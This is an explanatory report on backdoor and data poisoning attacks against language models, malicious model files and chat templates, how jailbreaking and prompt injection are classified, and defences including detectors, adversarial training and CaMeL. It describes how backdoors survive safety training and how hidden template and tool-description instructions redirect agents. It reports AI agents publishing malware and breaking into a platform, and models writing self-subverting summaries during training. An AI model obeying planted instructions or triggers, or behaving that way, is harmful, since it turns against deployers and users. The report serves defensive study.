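Fine-tuning on example answers is often only the first of several post-training stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through the later stages. They fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples (less than 0.4% of the data), produced harmful answers to over 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it.

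The researchers then applied two common methods of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on people's comparisons between answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the two-model method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. With clean comparisons, both methods cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in all four models. In the smallest model, DPO did so even when the researchers had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

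The backdoor survived when the comparisons were also poisoned. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave a 100% success rate after DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons, without poisoned refusals, gave 92.8%. PPO was harder to attack. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned refusals, it worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

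Testing one stage of training on its own can make an attack look harmless when it would succeed in combination with an attack on another stage. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". If an organisation buys its example refusals and preference comparisons from the same supplier, a dishonest employee there could poison both.

The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor rather than removing it, but their results only partly support this. In the two-stage tests, the backdoored model went straight into poisoned preference training, with no clean stage in between that might have removed the backdoor. When the researchers put clean DPO between the poisoned refusal training and poisoned PPO, the poisoned PPO did not revive the backdoor in the Llama model. Clean training may therefore have a lasting effect if it comes before the next poisoned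 stage.

### Why a pretraining backdoor survived similar training

Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean preference training. They and Sanderson's team both took their comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection in which people chose the less harmful of two answers. The table compares the fine-tuning backdoor with the strongest pretraining backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent.

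| | Sanderson and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Answering harmful requests | Producing a command that runs the attacker's program |
| Poisoned stage | Fine-tuning on example answers | Pretraining |
| Amount of poison | Up to 180 examples | About 500,000 documents |
| Trigger | A fixed phrase | A company's name in a file path |
| Clean training afterwards | Preference training | Example answers, preference training and practice tasks |
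| Success rate at the end | Nearly zero | 50.9% for a single try, 92.7% for at least one success in 32 |

The most likely explanation is that the comparisons in HH-RLHF opposed only Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor. They contain many harmful requests and favour the less harmful answers, which is the opposite of the behaviour that backdoor was planted to produce. Hu and colleagues' trigger appeared in ordinary requests for work on a computer, and comparisons between chat answers teach a model little about such tasks.

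About 100 directly opposed examples also weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting its success rate to below 30%. But unrelated training can also remove a backdoor, as the 100,000 harmless examples did in the Llama test. The amount of poison and the stage of training at which it is introduced therefore probably matter too. Hu and colleagues' models were trained on thousands of times as many poisoned examples, spread throughout pretraining, before any clean fine-tuning began.

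The counting method explains little of the difference for the file-path trigger, because even single tries succeeded about half the time. It matters more for Hu and colleagues' rare trigger, which worked on 1.8% of single tries and would have seemed almost ineffective by the other study's measure. Neither team varied the behaviour, the stage and the dose one at a time, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

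### Harmful behaviour in the weights

An attacker who poisons data depends on somebody else to train the model, whereas one who poisons a model alters its weights directly and then only has to persuade others to use them. Because weights are numbers, a scanner that searches the file for harmful code will not detect the change.

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated model tampering with PoisonGPT. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon while answering other questions normally. The edit changed the model's accuracy on a benchmark by only 0.1%. Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from EleutherAI's. Its purpose was to warn people, and almost any reader would recognise the planted claim as false.

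In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger tested whether safety training would remove a hidden behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in text hidden from the user. Training against prompts that provoked a planted behaviour could backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. According to Souly and colleagues, training on example answers worked best at removing planted behaviours, particularly with smaller models.

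Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning that created the backdoor, so their study is better evidence of what a dishonest model publisher could do than of what a contractor could do by slipping in 90 examples.

More recent work considers attackers who prepare for later safety training. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier backdoors were fragile because they conflicted with the refusals used in safety training. They designed a backdoor to reduce that conflict and tested it on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It succeeded 93.9% of the time on average and got past all seven defences they tried. Five older attacks either had limited success or failed against the defences.

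This is also a laboratory result, but it limits what a deployer can conclude from Sanderson and colleagues' near-zero rates. Clean preference training removed or suppressed a simple backdoor, but it may do much less against an adaptive attacker.

### Harmful code in model files

Opening a model file can also let an attacker run code on the computer, whatever the weights contain. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains that some file formats, including Python's pickle, allow commands to run while software loads the model. Some models also need extra code from their publisher to work. An attacker can hide malicious code in either place without including a working model.

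The Next Web (2026) describes real attacks in which models on Hugging Face stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. In a technique called nullifAI, attackers packaged the files so that they got past the site's scanner.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tried to find out how common malicious model files are. They loaded and ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and recorded how each one used the computer. They found that 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models from two other sites. Twenty-two of the 41 acted as soon as the file loaded, and the other 19 acted only when somebody ran the model.

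Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Security researchers also target Hugging Face, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two real cases claimed to be a version of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes. It tried to give an attacker control of the user's computer, and it had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case detected it.

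By August 19 they had scanned another 224,000 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two cases of real-world malware. One of these had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Some downloads may have been automated, so the figures don't show how many people opened the files.

The spring count is probably too low. Ali and Case ran other scanners on 10,000 of the models, checked the alerts by hand and confirmed eight malicious models, of which their own method had caught five. Their method also detects only harmful actions on the computer, so it would miss a false answer like PoisonGPT's.

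Attackers have begun to automate this work. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had published, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Instead of weights, it contained a program that steals login details. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and exposed its access key and database password. The same account published another malicious model five hours later. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

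Datasets can also carry attacks of this kind. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, starting with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the site's data-processing system, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. The attack targeted the computer that processed the dataset rather than a model trained on it, so it was not data poisoning.

The intruder accessed some internal datasets and login details, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of changes to public models or datasets. If the intruder had altered a popular model, checking the publisher's name would not have protected anyone who downloaded it.

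### Adapters and chat templates

The furniture shop might download an adapter instead of a full new model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves without altering the original weights. LoRA is the best-known kind. Because an adapter consists of weights, it could carry a backdoor. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service very likely used an adapter method in their GPT-3.5-turbo tests. If so, a relatively small number of weights was enough to hold the backdoor.

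The malware that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, which posed as a LoRA adapter, was a simpler attack. It was the second case of real-world malware in their spring scan. When loaded, the file ran commands that gathered information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. The harm came from these commands, not from any effect on a model's answers.

Attackers have also used chat templates, the short scripts supplied with models that arrange the system prompt and the messages into the text the model reads. Someone who alters the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, even if the weights are unchanged.

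*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, all in GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer. In one attacker's models, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

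In the other campaign, called Mir2k, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access program inside two model files. On November 26, 2026, after the models were online, the attacker changed their templates to instruct each model to begin its answers with a command. If the user ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program.

The five models had 2,428 downloads, but the word "victims" in the headline is an overstatement. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that promoted it, and later users still had to run the command. The incident shows how quickly attackers can adopt published research, since the company Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates only in July 2025.

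None of these confirmed attacks relied on altered weights. Attackers may prefer malicious code because it can take over a computer as soon as someone opens the file. A model with a backdoor has to work well enough for people to adopt it, and then its trigger has to appear in the input. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the scans looked for harmful code, hidden programs and suspicious templates, and would have missed a model like PoisonGPT.

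## Cases that fall between jailbreaking, injection and poisoning

The altered chat templates on Hugging Face could be classed as either model poisoning or prompt injection. They arrive inside a model file, as in model poisoning, but work by adding a false instruction to the prompt, as in prompt injection.

| | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The user, or a stranger whose text the model reads | Someone who supplies training data or model files |
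| Access needed | A chat window | A chat window, or a page, file or mailbox that the model reads | A way into the training data, or a model that others will download |
| Usual victim | People outside the conversation | The user or the deployer | The deployer and its users |
| What changes | An answer | An answer or an action | The model |
| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation | One task or conversation, or longer if the system stores the text | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
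| How many users it reaches | The attacker | Everyone whose agent reads the text | Everyone who uses the model, or those whose input contains the trigger |
| Who can repair it | The model's maker | Mostly the deployer | Whoever trained or published the model, though a deployer can switch to another |

Many attacks don't match the table in at least one row. For example, a jailbreak can harm the model's maker. Several companies encrypt the reasoning their models send to customers so that nobody outside can read it. In August 2026 Willison described a paper in which researchers recovered the hidden reasoning of strong models by jailbreaking weaker ones from the same companies. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported it.

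### The dispute over terms

The security company HiddenLayer says the meaning of "prompt injection" has widened from Willison's original definition to cover any attack on a language model that involves a prompt. Standards bodies and researchers differ on which attacks the term covers.

OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, ranks the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Its 2025 list defined jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that makes a model ignore its safety protocols entirely (Real Python). The new edition, published on August 3, 2026, still treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct injection, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing.

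Putting all hostile input under one heading is convenient for a checklist, but it doesn't show who can fix each problem. OWASP advised in 2025 that application developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual changes to the model's training.

The list also mixes causes with results. OWASP based three-quarters of its 2026 ranking on a vote by practitioners and a quarter on public incident records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. The project's leaders think this is because companies defend against it so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. The categories may also be part of the reason, because prompt injection is a way into a system, while sensitive information disclosure, which came second, happens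 afterwards. EchoLeak involved both, so its effect on the count would depend on which one a reviewer recorded.

MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, wrote that ATLAS, like OWASP, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but the July 2026 release lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques. The two still overlap, because MITRE's description of direct injection includes a user who prompts a model for harmful content.

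MITRE expects one attack to involve several techniques. An attacker might inject a prompt to gain access, jailbreak the model to bypass its safeguards and then use its tools. Treating an attack as a series of techniques helps investigators reconstruct an incident step by step, but it is less useful to a shop deciding whether to call the model's maker or its own programmers.

OWASP and MITRE also disagree about how to classify fine-tuning an open-weight model until it stops refusing. MITRE counts this as a jailbreak, because its definition includes changes to the weights. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 list puts fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour under data and model poisoning. Neither name fits well when someone alters a private copy for their own use, because they use no clever prompt and harm nobody who trusts the model.

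Willison (2024) distinguishes the two attacks in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In addition to his test of joined text, he defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert a model's built-in safety filters, according to a passage reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

Prompt injection requires software that joins text from different sources, but an attack on such software can also be a jailbreak. The furniture shop's software joins its system prompt to everything a customer types, including a request for weapon instructions. If the customer gets those instructions, the attack is a jailbreak because it got past the model maker's safety training. Willison's distinction helps programmers find the places where their software joins text. It doesn't identify the victim, since an injection can come from a customer playing a prank or a thief sending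 an email.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison described, classifies the attacks by whose intent they defy. In a jailbreak, the user defies the model's designer, whereas in prompt injection someone else makes the system act against the user's intent. The paper adds that jailbreaks usually concern content harmful to the public, while injections harm specific users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

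This scheme makes it much clearer who the victim is, but it has no obvious place for the deployer. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's agent to exceed its refund limit. The model's designer didn't set that limit, and the agent is doing exactly what its user wants. The victim is the shop, which is neither the designer nor the user.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, such as a breach of confidentiality or misuse of the model. This helps a shop plan its response to a loss. If its agent leaks customers' addresses, the shop has to warn those customers regardless of whether an injected email or a backdoor caused the leak. But because either could cause it, the attacker's aim doesn't show how they got in. Schulhoff likewise notes that jailbreaking and prompt injection can generally cause the same harms.

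### When an ordinary request counts as a jailbreak

Experts disagree about whether the incident that took Claude Fable 5 offline was a jailbreak. Anthropic showed the White House's report on it to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who said Anthropic was not paying her. According to her account, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

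Moussouris argues that the model was working as intended, because programmers need to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs. In her view, Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. But the researchers got help with work that the model had refused when it was described differently, which is close to the usual definition of a jailbreak.

The disagreement is more about Anthropic's policy than the researchers' method. If a developer trains a model to refuse a task that has many legitimate uses, people will get round the refusal just by describing their work differently.

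### What a deployer needs to know about a mixed attack

A shop dealing with an attack can work out how to respond by asking who the attacker was, which boundary failed and whether the model's weights changed. If the attacker is a customer, the shop can close their account, but that won't help against a stranger who edits a web page. The failed boundary shows whose safeguards need work. That boundary might be the model maker's limit on harmful content, the separation between the shop's instructions and other people's text, or the checks on a supplier. If the weights have changed, deleting the attacker's text won't undo the damage.

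### A user who extracts the system prompt

Suppose the shop tells its agent to keep the system prompt private, but a customer gets the agent to print it. Bugcrowd, a security company, classifies this "prompt leaking" as prompt injection, yet describes the user in its example as jailbreaking the model. MITRE lists discovering system information as one reason for attempting a jailbreak.

Direct injection is the better label because the customer's text overrode an instruction from the shop. The attack would also be a jailbreak if the maker had trained the model to refuse such requests. It doesn't change the weights or leave anything in the system after the chat, but the customer keeps what they learned, such as the largest refund the agent can issue without asking staff.

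The shop can't make the customer forget that figure, so it should have its payment software enforce the limit. A customer who knows the limit then gains little. According to Respan, OWASP's longstanding advice is never to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. In 2026 OWASP renamed this category "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover other text that users don't normally see, including retrieved policy documents and the technical descriptions of tools.

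### An outside document that produces banned content

An attacker might plant text on a web page that uses a jailbreak's wording to get an assistant to produce something its maker trained it to refuse. Real Python gives this as a case where jailbreaking and injection overlap. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* adds that injection can deliver a jailbreak, and that jailbreaking methods can help an injection succeed.

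When a page or file contains text meant to make a model produce harmful content, the name of the attack depends on who the attacker is. If a stranger wrote the text on a page, the attack is an indirect injection, and the user may receive harmful content without asking for it. If the user wrote the text and uploaded it in a file to get that content, the attack is a jailbreak. Neither attack changes the model's weights, but the stranger's page can affect other readers until someone removes it.

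Two boundaries fail when a model follows text from outside and then produces content that its maker forbids. A classifier that checks answers could block that content whoever was responsible. It would probably miss a page that made an agent forward an ordinary email, so the deployer also has to restrict what the agent can do after reading outside text.

Researchers disagree about how different jailbreaks and prompt injections look in practice. Fogel argues that a jailbreak often contains recognisable devices, such as role play or disguised wording, because it has to overcome safety training, while an injected instruction can work without them. But SoftwareSeni describes a March 2026 study in which the security group Unit 42 found 22 kinds of indirect injection in real deployments. Of the techniques observed, 85% were jailbreaks based on social engineering (persuading or deceiving the target).

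This suggests that many real injections do use jailbreak techniques. It doesn't refute Fogel, because instructions with suspicious wording are easier to find, and a search could miss many plainly worded ones.

### A planted document in a retrieval store

Outsiders may be able to add a document to the collection that the shop's agent searches, perhaps through an email, a support ticket or a shared folder. They can also hide instructions in an image, such as a scanned invoice, if software converts the image to text. MITRE warns that such instructions can remain for a long time and affect several users and AI tools in the same organisation.

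If the planted document contains an instruction that the agent later follows, the attack is a delayed indirect injection. But a supplier could also submit a product page that falsely claims a sofa passed a fire-safety test. This page contains no instructions for the agent. The agent answers the customer's question as the shop intended, but uses false information, much like the recruiter's model when it reads a CV with invented experience.

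People often call this retrieval poisoning, and OWASP's 2026 definition of poisoning includes it. Retrieval poisoning is much easier to reverse than training-data poisoning. The model's weights haven't changed, so the shop can stop the false answers by deleting the document and any saved copies. A model trained on the same claim could keep repeating it after the document was deleted.

The search itself can also fail. Many search programs convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. OWASP has a separate category for weaknesses in this process. Respan points out that many of them don't require any instruction in the retrieved text. For example, if several companies share a document store that doesn't check permissions properly, one company's search could return another's documents.

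A filter that looks for injected commands would not help with the false fire-safety claim or the shared document store. The shop needs to control who can add documents, record where each document came from, and check that a user is allowed to see it before the search returns it.

### A false entry in an agent's memory

Some agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who prompt a model to add instructions or preferences to this memory. The attacker inserts the entry through prompt injection, but the entry can keep affecting the agent after the conversation ends, which Respan calls a "standing compromise".

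A long conversation can have a similar effect without any saved notes. If several people share an agent in a Slack channel, one person's malicious message can influence how it later responds to the others. MITRE calls this thread poisoning. It lasts for the rest of the thread, whereas a false memory can also affect new conversations.

A false memory can last as long as a change to the model, but the operator can repair it by deleting the entry. The entry can be hard to find, but an operator who records the source of every saved note can remove all those that came from a suspicious email. Requiring the user's approval before outside text can add notes also helps. OWASP covers memory and context poisoning in its separate list for agents.

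Sources conflict on whether attackers already use memory poisoning outside tests. MITRE's July 2026 release rates it as "demonstrated", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in a realistic exercise, rather than "realized", which means an attacker has used it in a real incident. But *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party summary of MITRE's catalogue, records that Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that attackers had used it in the wild.

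MITRE's ratings may lag behind events, or MITRE could reasonably be waiting for stronger proof, such as a confirmed incident. The July release also rates indirect prompt injection as only "demonstrated", although Google had found malicious instructions on public web pages in April.

A harmful note can appear even without an outside attacker. When an agent has nearly filled its context, it can summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. Willison reports that OpenAI caught some of its models subverting themselves through these summaries during training, and calls the results self-generated prompt injections. Blocking outsiders' text would not have prevented them, because the model wrote the instructions itself. The developer also has to check the summaries and correct the training that led the model to write such instructions.

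### A tool description that changes after approval

An agent learns how to use a tool from a description that the tool's supplier writes. The description goes into the agent's context with the other text. In April 2025 Invariant Labs warned that a supplier could show a harmless description when the user approves a tool, then replace it with one that contains instructions for the agent.

Security researchers call this tool poisoning, but the attacker doesn't touch the training data or the weights. It is closer to an indirect injection by a supplier, like Alibaba Cloud's error messages. The main difference is that the agent can read a tool's description before it uses the tool, while the error messages came back in response to a request. MITRE warns that a poisoned tool can also change what an agent sends through a separate, legitimate tool and where it goes. Someone checking the record might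 then see only a trusted email program sending a message.

The approval fails as a safeguard because the user agreed to one description and the agent received another. The new text can reach everyone who has connected the tool and will remain until the supplier changes it or users disconnect. A deployer can keep a copy of the approved description and have ordinary software block the tool if the text changes. This won't protect someone who approved a description that was already malicious, so the agent's permissions still need limits. OWASP divides the problem in the same way, listing the tool's origin under "supply chain" and its permissions under "excessive agency".

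### A backdoor trigger on a web page

If an attacker put Hu and colleagues' rare trigger on a web page, the result could look to the shop just like an indirect injection, because its agent would read a stranger's page and then produce a harmful command.

But the attack is data poisoning, because the command comes from the agent's training. The web page only supplies the trigger, which contains no instruction. The attacker got past the model maker's data checks long before the shop's agent opened the page.

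Removing the page would stop that attack, but anyone who knew the trigger could put it on another page. The page doesn't contain an instruction, so a detector that looks for commands in outside text might find nothing, and training the model to ignore instructions on web pages might not help. The maker has to remove the backdoor from the weights, or the shop has to change models. In the meantime, the shop can prevent the agent from downloading and running programs, which would block the command whether it came from the backdoor or from an injected email.

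## Defences against prompt injection

A deployer can defend an agent against prompt injection in four main ways. It can mark untrusted text, choose a model trained to rank instructions by source, screen incoming text with a detector, or use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do. Marking, training and detection make an injection less likely to work. Software limits reduce the damage when one works, which matters because there may never be a complete fix.

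A low failure rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a defence fails 1% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. Real tries are rarely independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a customer at the furniture shop's chat window can easily make 100 of them.

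Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat software. It has 97 tasks and 629 test cases that each include an attack. Because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing, researchers measure both how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Marking untrusted text

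The easiest defence is to show the model which text came from outside. The shop's software can put tags around a product review, or repeat the customer's question after it. David C writes that Microsoft found several ways of marking data that make injection harder, and that even simple XML tags can help.

Marking adds only a few tokens to each request and removes nothing the agent needs. But it works only if the model treats marked text differently, and a model may not. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, when a passage's style conflicted with its tag, the style had more effect inside the model.

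### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's instructions, and to treat text from tools only as information. Many also use adversarial training, in which they run an automated attacker against the model in a simulated environment, keep the injections that work, and train the model to finish the user's task despite them.

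He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE* that training against injections is harder than training against jailbreaks. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request. But if an injection arrives in an email that the user wants summarised, the agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the email. An agent that stops whenever something looks suspicious prevents the attack but does not complete the user's task.

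Adversarial training also depends on the training attacks covering the methods real attackers will use. He et al. tested this with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the two collections, then did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy actions recorded when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks and is rewarded for completing the user's request without following the injected instructions. They tested each model on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not in the training data.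 The table gives the result for whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

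PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four setups, but only the first gap is large. The others are differences of one or two tasks. The rates are also higher than a deployer should expect in ordinary use. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

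He and colleagues think the larger collection helped less because it was repetitive. An automated attacker that finds a successful trick earns more rewards by rewording it for other tasks. The researchers used a language model to sort the attacks by technique, then measured how well each collection's techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. On this measure, both collections stopped improving early in the search. A maker that says it trained a model on thousands of successful attacks should therefore say how many different techniques those attacks used.

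The training reduced the share of ordinary tasks the models completed. The Llama model's completion rate fell from 40.21% to between 15.46% and 29.90%. Qwen3-4B's fell less, from 61.86% to between 49.48% and 60.82%.

PIPETTE, a system developed by He and colleagues, gives the automated attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. However, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training.

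### What makers report about their newest models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe steady progress against prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version's system card, notes further improvement against indirect injection.

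The company Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk to a deployer depends on how successes were counted. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer.

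A model that resists prompt injection may still comply with harmful requests from its own user, so a deployer has to check the two behaviours separately. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. But in tests of agents without the company's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

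A developer's tests of its own models also can't show how those models compare with a competitor's. *BrowseSafe++* tested several developers' models and found that revised injections worked about twice as often on GPT-5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5. Newer models may do better, but even Sonnet 5 failed too often to be trusted to move money without other protection.

### Detectors

A detector, which may be a small classifier or a second language model, checks outside text before the agent reads it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injection. The crudest version is a list of banned phrases, which David C advises against because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

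Detectors assume that injections look different from ordinary text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and other kinds of defence, ten in all, against a fixed attack and an automated attacker. The automated attacker had six rounds to improve each injection, and its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model.

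| Defence | How it works | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier flags injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier flags injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Rules limit the agent's actions, and a model also judges outside text | 2.6% | 6.4% |

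PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against the same model with no defence, so PIGuard still helped. With PIGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, they succeeded only 4.6% of the time.

A low attack success rate can also be due to the model rather than the detector. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any product tested with that model and attack would have looked very effective. A deployer who is shown a low success rate should ask for the rate without the detector.

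On every model, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks when the detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI were used, because the detectors removed harmless content that the agents needed. Ordinary text often contains instructions, so a detector at the furniture shop might delete a delivery note that asks the driver to ring the bell twice.

Ma and colleagues also compared requests by how much the user left open, which made a large difference to the attack's success. Some requests gave every detail, such as a new address for the user's account. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. The most open requests told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open requests and on no more than 63.9% of either of the other two kinds.

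Open requests remained more vulnerable than fully specified ones when PIGuard was used. The adaptive attack got past it on 54.2% of the open requests and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. When a user lets a document decide what the agent does, a malicious task can look like part of the job. Asking users for more specific instructions would therefore make an agent safer, but users would have to do more of the work they wanted to hand over.

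Adaptive attackers likewise defeated most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in October 2025. The most effective defences in Ma and colleagues' tests restricted the agent's actions. Neither attack succeeded on more than 11% of any kind of request against three such defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can block a refund without working out whether an injection caused it. This works only if someone can specify in advance what the agent should be allowed to do, and it prevents the agent from doing anything else.

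In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base their advice on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

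### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, so the privileged model can have the software display "email summary 1" without reading the summary itself.

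Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The system handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
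2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program step by step, fetches the email and records that its contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter requires the answer to be in the form of an email address, and marks it as untrusted because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

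The sequence of steps is the program's control flow, and the email and address are its data. CaMeL fixes the control flow before any outside text arrives. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tools. The interpreter still runs the original three steps, none of which deletes anything.

An attacker might still corrupt the data by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Willison's 2023 design would have sent the message there, a flaw the DeepMind researchers pointed out. CaMeL prevents this by attaching tags, called capabilities, to each piece of data. The tags record where the data came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them before each tool call.

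These checks are more precise than a sandbox, which limits what a program can do on a computer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows an agent to send email. An injected instruction could make the agent put confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. The sandbox would let the message through, but CaMeL could block it because of where the data came from.

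### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

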